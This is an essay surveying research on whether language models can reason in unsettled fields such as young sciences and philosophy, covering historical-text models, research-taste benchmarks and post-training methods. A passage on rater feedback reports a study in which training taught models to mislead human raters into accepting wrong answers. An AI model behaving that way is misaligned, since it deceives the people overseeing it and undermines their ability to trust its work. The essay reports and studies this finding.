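The opposite problem is that a model may learn too little about the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose knowledge becomes sparse well before 1840, because the court chronicles that supply much of its recent history stop at 1820 and the next set did not appear until 1856. Physics has a similar delay because results take years to reach textbooks and encyclopedias. A model with a cutoff of 1911 would have been trained on a great deal of writing about Newton but very little about the work of 1905 to 1911 on which general relativity depends.

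### Doubt in an old voice

A vintage model that can't find the right theory might still express doubt about the wrong one. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with a small model trained only on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. It compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for the model to predict, on sentences about real events and invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering an invasion of the Arab Empire. Perplexity was 2.4 times as high for the invented events.

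None of this showed in the model's answers. It used expressions such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of its responses to familiar kinds of questions, but only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones. The model had learned such expressions as a form of politeness from the old texts, in which an official would often tell the emperor "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two rates suggestive, because the figures come from a single training run, but models trained on English and Japanese also failed to express more doubt when they knew less.

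A model trained on Victorian physics would presumably copy Victorian physicists' confidence in the same way. Its internal signal might not help much either, because a correct account of space and time would have fitted the written record of 1899 very badly.

### Can a language model make the jump?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks larger vintage models would fail too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get the result. Induction finds a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents an explanation, either a hidden fact or a new rule.

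Mercury's orbit shows the difference between those two kinds of explanation. In the 19th century astronomers found that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. They kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Einstein later explained the same drift with a new theory of gravity.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and Mercury was the only known anomaly, so a learner that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's axioms either, because deduction has to start from axioms. Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining how physical situations would feel, such as being in an elevator.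 Language models could perhaps do the mathematics afterwards, Zahavy argues, but they are "structurally incapable" of this step. Zahavy thinks a system would need a simulated physical world to experiment in.

The historical point about Mercury explains why fitting the data better would not have been enough, but existing texts still contained a reason to look for a new theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Someone who had read both could see by 1911, without any new measurement, that at least one had to change. Developers can train a model to notice when two accepted theories conflict.

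Hla's experiment doesn't test the argument well either. The prompt already contained the elevator thought experiment, which Zahavy considers the hard part, and the model still made no progress. Its weakness at ordinary physics is enough to explain this.

Mathematics gives better evidence because researchers there have used far more capable models. In May 2026, four months after Zahavy's paper, an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Zhang reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance. The AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching through possibilities. Mullainathan adds that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make the kind of leap Einstein made.

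Someone has to think of an arrangement that breaks a conjecture of this kind before anyone can prove that it does. AI can therefore propose explanations or constructions that nobody had written down, and the broad claim that it has no mechanism for abduction looks wrong. A narrower claim about axioms still stands, because Einstein had to replace the accepted rules, while the AI worked within rules that mathematicians already accept and a proof could show whether its idea was right.

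Even this difference is smaller than it looks, since physicists in 1911 could also check a theory of gravity against the observed drift of Mercury's orbit. In 1915 Einstein calculated the drift from his new theory and got the observed value. A system that proposed many theories of gravity could have ruled out nearly all of them with the same calculation. We still don't know whether a language model would ever propose the right one, but "structurally incapable" is too strong.

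An experiment with simulated planets also supports Zahavy. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, then checked whether it had worked out the law. It had not, and used a different wrong law for each system. So a model can learn something useful about orbits without finding the simple rule behind them, even when the data contain no errors. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa, the study's lead author, stresses that the study asked only whether models have found such rules so far, not whether they can.

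### What the old record leaves out

Vintage models also lack much of the evidence that changed scientists' minds. For example, Philipp Lenard published in 1902 that brighter light does not give each electron more energy in the photoelectric effect, so no text from before 1900 could have suggested Einstein's explanation. The measurements of heat radiation that led Max Planck to quantum theory date from 1900 itself. A prompt can describe such results, but whoever writes it already knows which of them turned out to matter. That is the reason for giving the system a laboratory in the Einstein test, and none of these vintage models had one.

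Both talkie and TypewriterLM also learned almost entirely from English text, while Einstein, Planck and Wegener published mainly in German. Their training text contains few scientific papers of any kind. TypewriterLM's main scientific collection, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13% of its 54 billion tokens. The rest is mostly library books, including many novels and law books. Such a model has learned what was available to the general English reader in 1913, which differs from what a physicist in Berlin knew.

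Nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed a test that required rediscovering relativity. Easier historical tests would reveal more about small models. Perry published his objection to Kelvin in 1895, so testers could give Kelvin's calculation to a model with a cutoff of 1894 and ask which assumption the calculation depends on most. Perry could answer that question without new observations or axioms.

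Continental drift would be a good test for a model with a 1930 cutoff, because Wegener's book and the main objections to it had appeared in English by then. A model that copied the majority would reject drift altogether, while one that weighed the evidence would take the matching fossils and rocks seriously but reject Wegener's proposed mechanism.

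## How well do current models reason in fields without settled answers?

Today's best models are far more capable than any vintage model. In AI research, itself a young science, they now choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. But when they pick the better of two research proposals, they agree with experienced researchers barely more often than chance. The evidence for this contrast comes from two tests published in 2026, TasteVal and TASTE.

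### Choosing experiments

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the part that concerns experiments. It gives models eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next. The second model is always the same, so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison.

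For comparison, 24 human experts worked on the same problems in the same way, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best result. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a result, divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model scores 2.

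The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

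The model sees a score after every experiment, so a bad idea uses some computing time and is then easy to abandon. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback, and they note that this choice may overstate models' progress. Much research offers no such feedback, or offers it only after months of work.

### Judging proposals

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested models' judgment without feedback. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and says which is better, but nobody carries out either one.

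Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from real ones. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

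The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing at random on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs come from 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

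Part of the problem may be that models learn in post-training to follow instructions closely. Each proposal responded to a question, and the rubric told the human raters not to dwell on how well the proposal answered it. The models were given the same rubric but still focused on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals that answered the same question rose by 17 percentage points. But there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more right answers.

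Examples of the researchers' earlier judgments helped some models but not others. The models often used these examples to find shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such shortcuts may predict a researcher's choice, but they have little to do with whether the proposal is good.

### Truth or agreement?

TASTE measures agreement with experts. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, calls agreement with humans the "main metric" in its post on the test. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

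Before discussion, experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time about which of two proposals they preferred. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and it rose further when they required a two-point difference in scores. They always compared researchers with people outside their own discussion pair, so the rise can't simply be due to two people persuading each other.

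Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can settle.

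Scattered errors in the researchers' labels can't explain the models' low scores. Suppose that one proposal in every pair is better, and that researchers identify it 87% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two researchers would then agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), which matches the estimate. A perfect judge would agree with the labels 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time.

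Errors shared by the ten researchers could have lowered the models' scores. The researchers came from two organizations, and if they all overrated the same fashionable kind of proposal, a model that judged those proposals correctly would lose points. But Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Order doesn't affect which proposal is better, so at least some of the error comes from the models.

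### Predicting results in young sciences

A test can avoid relying on expert opinion by having models predict the results of experiments. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, does this for neuroscience. Each question shows two versions of a paper's abstract, the original and one with altered results, and the task is to pick the original. The models chose the version to which they assigned the higher probability as text. Although the models were small by today's standards, they were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts.

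This result is surprisingly good for a literature with many small studies and unreliable findings. One explanation is that a prediction can draw on many related studies, so their independent errors largely cancel. A human expert may remember only a few of these studies, while a model has been trained on most of them. As with the weak chess players, the model's probabilities already reflect something like a vote among those studies.

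But BrainBench scores a model against what a paper reported, which may be wrong. In 1950, a model that predicted the next paper would report 48 human chromosomes would have matched the paper nearly every time, though the true number is 46. When a whole field makes the same mistake, the model that has learned the mistake best gets the highest score. We can detect this only by checking predictions against results that later, better experiments have confirmed, and those don't exist yet for the newest questions.

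Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to research on language models. They collected pairs of competing ideas that researchers had already tested, and asked models and human experts which idea in each pair had done better. A model with extra training for the task was right 64% of the time and the experts 49%, while models without that training did no better than guessing. Experts can therefore be poor at predicting which idea will work, another reason not to treat their preferences in TASTE as the truth. The result also suggests that models can learn some of this judgment when somebody has collected the outcomes.

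### Choosing what to study

Choosing a question worth asking seems harder for models than working out how to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models' ideas with published work by a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies, but mostly did not pick better questions.

This makes sense given what the written record contains. Textbooks explain how to separate cause from coincidence in a study, and reviewers broadly agree on the common mistakes. The importance of a question is more a matter of opinion, and researchers seldom write down why they decided not to pursue one.

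METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw something similar when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. This was a single task, and stronger models have appeared since. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1, but limited that claim to tasks whose results can be verified.

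### Grading philosophical arguments

Philosophy has no experimental results to predict. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people can often judge an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

Utilitarianism, for example, is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. One objection is that the theory fails if the universe contains infinite well-being. Both a utilitarian and an opponent can see that this objection, though strong in general, is nearly irrelevant against someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

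Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of each. Experts rated every critique on several scales, including whether it is correct, how central its target is and how much damage it does. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts' ratings.

One position concerns the old claim that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. It offers this counterexample:

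1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what somebody believes, which is a factual claim even if the belief is a moral one. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content", and called this a well-known fallacy. A better critique attacks the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

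Opus 4 seems to have recognized a familiar complaint without checking whether it applied here. Cooper and colleagues describe this failure as fairly typical. They found that models avoided some of these mistakes when examples in the prompt encouraged them to reason more thoroughly.

One study measured how often models from 2025 and earlier ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting worse mistakes more heavily. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better. This was not guaranteed, since pretraining text contains plenty of bad philosophy and post-training can teach a model to agree with its user.

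Letting a model think at length before answering, which helps a great deal in mathematics, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over well to other fields. That may be changing, since Fable 5 improved on TASTE from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. However, no other model gained from extra effort in both versions of that test.

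### Progress and its limits

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. A model with the best possible judgment would score only about 85, because the human ratings are noisy.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper and colleagues combine this test with two others, one of which checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should not give "humans have free will and determinism is true" a higher probability than "humans have free will". The test uses 567 such checks that the team approved by hand, and even the best models still fail many of them. These failures are evidence of bad reasoning regardless of anyone's opinion about free will.

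Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the combined index, with 73.6 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and the estimated ceiling is about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. If that continues, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect that in about a year models will approach the ceiling for judging arguments.

A high score on that test mostly means agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. To check Cooper's ratings, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. The other raters agree with Cooper much more than the models do, so the ratings aren't merely one person's quirks. But the raters work on similar questions and several are close colleagues, so they could well share blind spots that their agreement can't reveal.

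Cooper and colleagues also suspect that a model could score well just by noticing the style and length of the critiques, without judging their arguments. In the 2025 version, the critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves were nearly always strong.

### Newcomb's problem

The third test in the index, on decision theory, shows how a model can reason almost perfectly about an open question. The field's best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

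If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way, taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39% favored taking both boxes, 31% favored taking one, and the rest gave other answers.

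A model could match this survey exactly by answering "both" 39% of the time and "one" 31% of the time, without understanding either argument. It would be reproducing the spread of opinion, much as a base model reproduces a 70/30 split over the number of chromosomes.

Other questions about the same puzzle do have definite answers, such as how reliable the predictor must be for people who take one box to do better on average. If the predictor is right with probability p, people who take one box get an average of p × $1,000,000, while people who take both get an average of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box therefore does better on average when p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Philosophers on both sides accept this calculation but disagree about whether it should guide the choice.

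Cooper and colleagues score only the questions that have correct answers. The index includes 407 of these, about situations in which somebody can predict a model's behavior or the model deals with copies of itself. Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Another 130 unscored questions record which decision theory a model favors.

In an earlier dataset, which Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, models that did better on the questions with correct answers also leaned more towards evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The answers alone don't show whether this is a small piece of evidence for that theory or has another explanation. People who discuss the puzzle online may favor one box more than professional philosophers do, and better models may have absorbed more of those discussions.

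### The comparison with mathematics

Cooper and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a question that is not philosophical in their sense. It was open at the time, but everybody agreed on what would count as an answer. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a new model, reports that the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It also reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

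No existing text contained the solutions to these open problems, so a model can find an answer even when the written record lacks it. But mathematics has the advantage that a program can check proofs. If each of a model's attempts at a proof has only a 1% chance of being correct, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing a correct proof, and the program will identify it.

Now suppose the attempts are philosophical arguments, and the only judge accepts 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If five of 500 attempts are good, the judge accepts three of them and 198 of the bad ones, so about 1.5% of the accepted arguments are good. Generating more attempts would give a philosopher more arguments to read without making it clearer which to believe.

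### What explains the gap?

Models do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE, although both concern AI research and its young, fast-changing literature, so a confused record can't fully explain where models fail. Models are also getting steadily better at judging philosophical arguments, even though philosophy's record is more contested still. Gaps in the record may matter more. Journals and websites contain many papers but very few rejected proposals with honest explanations of why they were rejected, so models have had little chance to learn how researchers decide what to reject.

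Whether answers can be checked probably explains a good part of the gap. When they can, developers can reward right answers in training, and a model can discard its failed attempts as it works. This explanation fits the pattern in METR's evaluations and the small effect of extra thinking on philosophical judgment. But nobody seems to have measured the effect of checkable answers directly, for example by training a model on the same subject with and without them.

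But models judge philosophical arguments much better than chance, even though those judgments can't be checked either. The difference may be that a philosophical argument contains everything needed to judge it. A reader can judge Aunt Dahlia's argument just by understanding its three sentences. Judging a research proposal requires guessing how experiments will turn out and how much the results will matter, which were the two largest sources of disagreement among the researchers in TASTE.

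The tests also exaggerate the contrast. TasteVal compares models with experts on results that both can measure, while TASTE compares them on the experts' own preferences, where even a perfect judge would lose points. The difference between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% is about 16 pairs of proposals.

Carrying out the proposals would be a better test of who judges them well. The human proposals on which Baig and colleagues modeled theirs allow for four months of work and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, computing for all 50 proposals in TASTE would cost up to $3 million. The results would show whether the models' or the researchers' expectations about the facts were more accurate, though people could still disagree about which results were worth having. Newcomb's problem has no comparable test, because both sides already agree on how much money each choice would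 bring.

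## Can further training supply what the record lacks?

A model that has learned a field's mistakes needs information from somewhere else to correct them. In post-training, that information can come from a program that checks answers, from events that show whether a prediction was right, or from people who rate what the model writes. Researchers have also tried to improve a model by making its answers consistent with one another, which adds no new information. Checking programs and real events don't depend on what people believe, but hardly any philosophical questions can be checked in either way.

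### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers largely use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which means a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. For example, the model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One common method compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to write the right solutions and less likely to write the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

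Training that rewards correct answers can fix an error that every source shares. If all the textbooks contained the same wrong formula, the model would only need to produce a better one occasionally for the rewards to reinforce it. But someone has to be able to check the answers. For unsettled fields, the hope is that a model learns general habits, such as looking for its own mistakes, from checkable problems and applies them to problems that can't be checked.

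*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason well in mathematics. Most models' gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most, so the researchers compared two methods on the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and another learned from rewards for right answers. The table gives average scores in percent.

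| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model's other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other tasks. Imitation helped with other reasoning but made the model worse at tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. It also changed the model's internal numbers more than reinforcement learning did. But all of these tests have answer keys, including the ones on science, planning and medicine, so the experiment shows only that practice in one checkable field can help in another, not that it can help in an unsettled one.

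*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) included open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, in its experiments. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each and had a larger model judge the replies. On one test of conversation, the original model's replies won 4.3% of comparisons. Training on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, raised this to 29.9%, so some of the benefit carried over to conversation. Training on ordinary chat requests, with rewards based on human preferences, raised it to 61.2%.

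Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. A copy trained on questions from many subjects won 35.1% of comparisons, and a similar model trained on 46 times as many questions won 30.3%. The copy trained on chat requests scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, close to the 79.8% scored by the copy trained on mathematics and up from 71.6% for the original model. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference-based rewards may partly track correct reasoning.

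The conversation scores measure which replies another model preferred, so they don't show that the reasoning in those replies was better. To test carry-over directly, researchers could train a model only on checkable problems and then measure how well it finds flaws in philosophical arguments. Extra thinking helped only a little in Cooper and colleagues' tests, which suggests that carry-over to philosophy was weak in the models of 2025.

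### Rewards from real events

Forecasting questions extend this kind of training to subjects such as politics and economics, where experts often disagree. The model gives a probability that an event will happen, and the training procedure scores that probability once the outcome is clear. A common penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If 70% of a group of events happen, a model that assigns each event a probability of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, and one that assigns each 99% receives 0.29.

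The best answer is 70%, as it was for the divided record on chromosomes, but here 70% is the share of events that happen rather than the share of passages that make a given claim. Repeating a popular mistake brings no reward unless the mistake also predicts events.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. It matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, and its probabilities became much better calibrated. The model described earlier that predicts which of two AI research ideas worked better also learned from past results.

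The researcher Carl Shulman described the main limit on further training in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A model can practice on millions of separate games of Go, but there is only one world economy, and its parts affect one another. Large historical events are also connected. Rewarding a model for predicting quantum mechanics from the knowledge of 1900 also gives it a hint about nuclear weapons, so a later question about them is no longer a fair test.

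Under the formula for correlated sources, if a model's errors on different questions have an average correlation of 0.01, even a million questions provide no more information about its accuracy than about 100 independent ones. Shulman expects training on long-range forecasts to help a model apply abilities it already has, but not to create basic abilities the way playing millions of games can.

A young science will produce outcomes that a model can be trained on, though they may take years. But nothing that happens in 2030 will settle whether people have free will. A model could be trained to forecast which view philosophers will hold in 2030, but this would reward it for predicting opinion.

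### Ratings by people

When nobody can check an answer, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and use its scores as rewards. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two answers' scores. An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of the time. The score reflects everything that makes people prefer an answer, including its accuracy, clarity and apparent confidence.

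Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that raters approve of 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Raters then approve of 65% of all the answers. If the model learns to write wrong answers so persuasively that raters approve of 65% of the wrong ones, overall approval rises to 77.5%, although still only half of the model's answers are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their raters had only a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing the raters, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for programming. The researchers could detect this only because they had the right answers. If the same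 thing happened with philosophical arguments, the approval rate would rise and nobody would have an answer key to reveal the errors.

Models have become much more persuasive since. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. When a model can change experts' minds whether or not it is right, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is right.

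Ratings still contain useful information, since the preference-based rewards in Yin and colleagues' experiment improved performance in mathematics too. How much ratings help with philosophy probably depends on whether the raters can recognize the mistakes. A trained philosopher given an hour would catch many equivocations that a hurried rater would miss, but more time would help less with a mistake that most philosophers make.

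### Making a model agree with itself

A model may know more about a subject than its raters do. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to make use of this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It takes a set of unlabeled claims and searches for the combination of "true" and "false" labels that fits together best according to the model. The score for a set of labels is

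U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives those labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled true. The number α sets how much weight P gets. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% probability after seeing the other three, P is −0.42. If it can only guess, giving each label 50%, P is worse, at −2.77.

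The search starts by labeling about eight claims at random. It then picks one claim at a time, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

Training models on their own labels worked as well or nearly as well as training them on correct labels or labels from human raters. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.9% after training on its own labels and 92.0% after training on the correct ones. For a smaller Llama model judging solutions to school mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 77.0% and 78.1%. At picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the model scored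 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with labels from human raters.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. A reward model from Anthropic did the scoring.

The TruthfulQA result suggests that a model can overcome popular misconceptions by making its answers consistent. But the correct answers to those questions are easy to find in the written record, and the test itself may have been in the model's pretraining data. Wen and colleagues could not check this for Llama, though they point out that the data for the Claude assistant cannot have been in pretraining.

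The method also failed completely in one test. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can bring out a concept only if the model already has it and connects it with the question.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) showed that similar methods can also bring out the wrong concept. The tests used political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. When the task was to judge accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by leaning instead, apparently because that difference was more salient to the model. The paper tested a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that takes less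 compute, so the original method might do somewhat better.

They also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the political claims, but none of the methods did this reliably. That is a serious weakness in philosophy, where a model needs to recognize which questions it can't answer.

A set of false labels passes these tests easily if the labels are consistent with each other. Given a list of claims about human chromosomes, a model trained on the biology of 1950 could label "body cells have 48" and "sperm cells have 24" as true, and "body cells have 46" and "sperm cells have 23" as false. These labels don't contradict each other, and the model could predict each one from the rest. The correct labels are just as consistent, but they would score worse because the model would assign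 them a lower probability.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this example. It proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well. That condition plausibly holds for school mathematics, but we can't assume it for a question where the written record is mostly wrong. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, could each label a long list of moral claims consistently, and the method would presumably choose whichever set of labels was more predictable to the model.

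### Can people recognize good philosophy?

The computer scientist Wei Dai thinks philosophy will be especially hard for AI to learn. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares it with drawing hands, which image generators of the time did badly, often with extra or missing fingers. Both tasks had too little good training data. The problem with hands was easier to fix, because anyone can see when a drawn hand has six fingers, photographers can take more pictures of hands, and people understand how hands work. Philosophy lacks these advantages, so good new work is slow to produce and it is hard to tell whether a model is improving.

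Dai argues that people write a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognize the good, citing as one example the many professional philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Rating philosophy would be difficult because those philosophers could cite Dai's preference for one box as bad philosophy. A reader of Dai's essay raises a similar problem about whole traditions. Philosophers trained in the analytic tradition, which emphasizes logic and explicit argument, and phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, may dismiss each other's work. Dai's partial answer is to first work out what people in each tradition are doing when they do philosophy, which nobody yet understands well.

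Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is more hopeful. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts, such as life, to unfamiliar cases, such as a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation. Philosophers propose a general principle, compare it with their judgments about particular cases, and revise either one until they fit.

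Carlsmith suspects that some of these questions have no objectively correct answer. In that case, the aim is an AI that extends human concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of this, and thinks the main difficulty will be getting it to reason this way in practice. If a question about the word "life" has no hidden answer, success may require only agreement with careful human judgment. But many philosophers think questions about free will or consciousness do have correct answers, and on those questions people could agree and still be wrong.

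Carlsmith proposes several methods, including collecting excellent examples of people reasoning through new cases, having the best available judges rate the results, and studying how AI systems behave when they reflect on their own principles. Tools that reveal a model's internal reasoning could help people judge how it reached a conclusion. Carlsmith acknowledges that ethics and much of philosophy never get the kind of feedback that forecasts eventually get, and that a later consensus could also be wrong.

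In a reply, Dai objects that human feedback is slow and expensive, and may become unreliable once a very capable AI is optimizing for it. Dai adds that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much. Developers would apparently have to either impose one tradition on everyone or have AI reproduce the whole range of human views, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith treats the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow much like that of whose values it should follow, and does not try to settle it.

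### A ladder of graders

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to train AI to reason better than its human raters. Philosophers would grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to produce systems that reason somewhat better than the philosophers do. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders are meant to reward skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

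This depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. The essay points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, an influential moral philosopher, did very good work than to match it. But one reader says it isn't obvious why this should be true in general.

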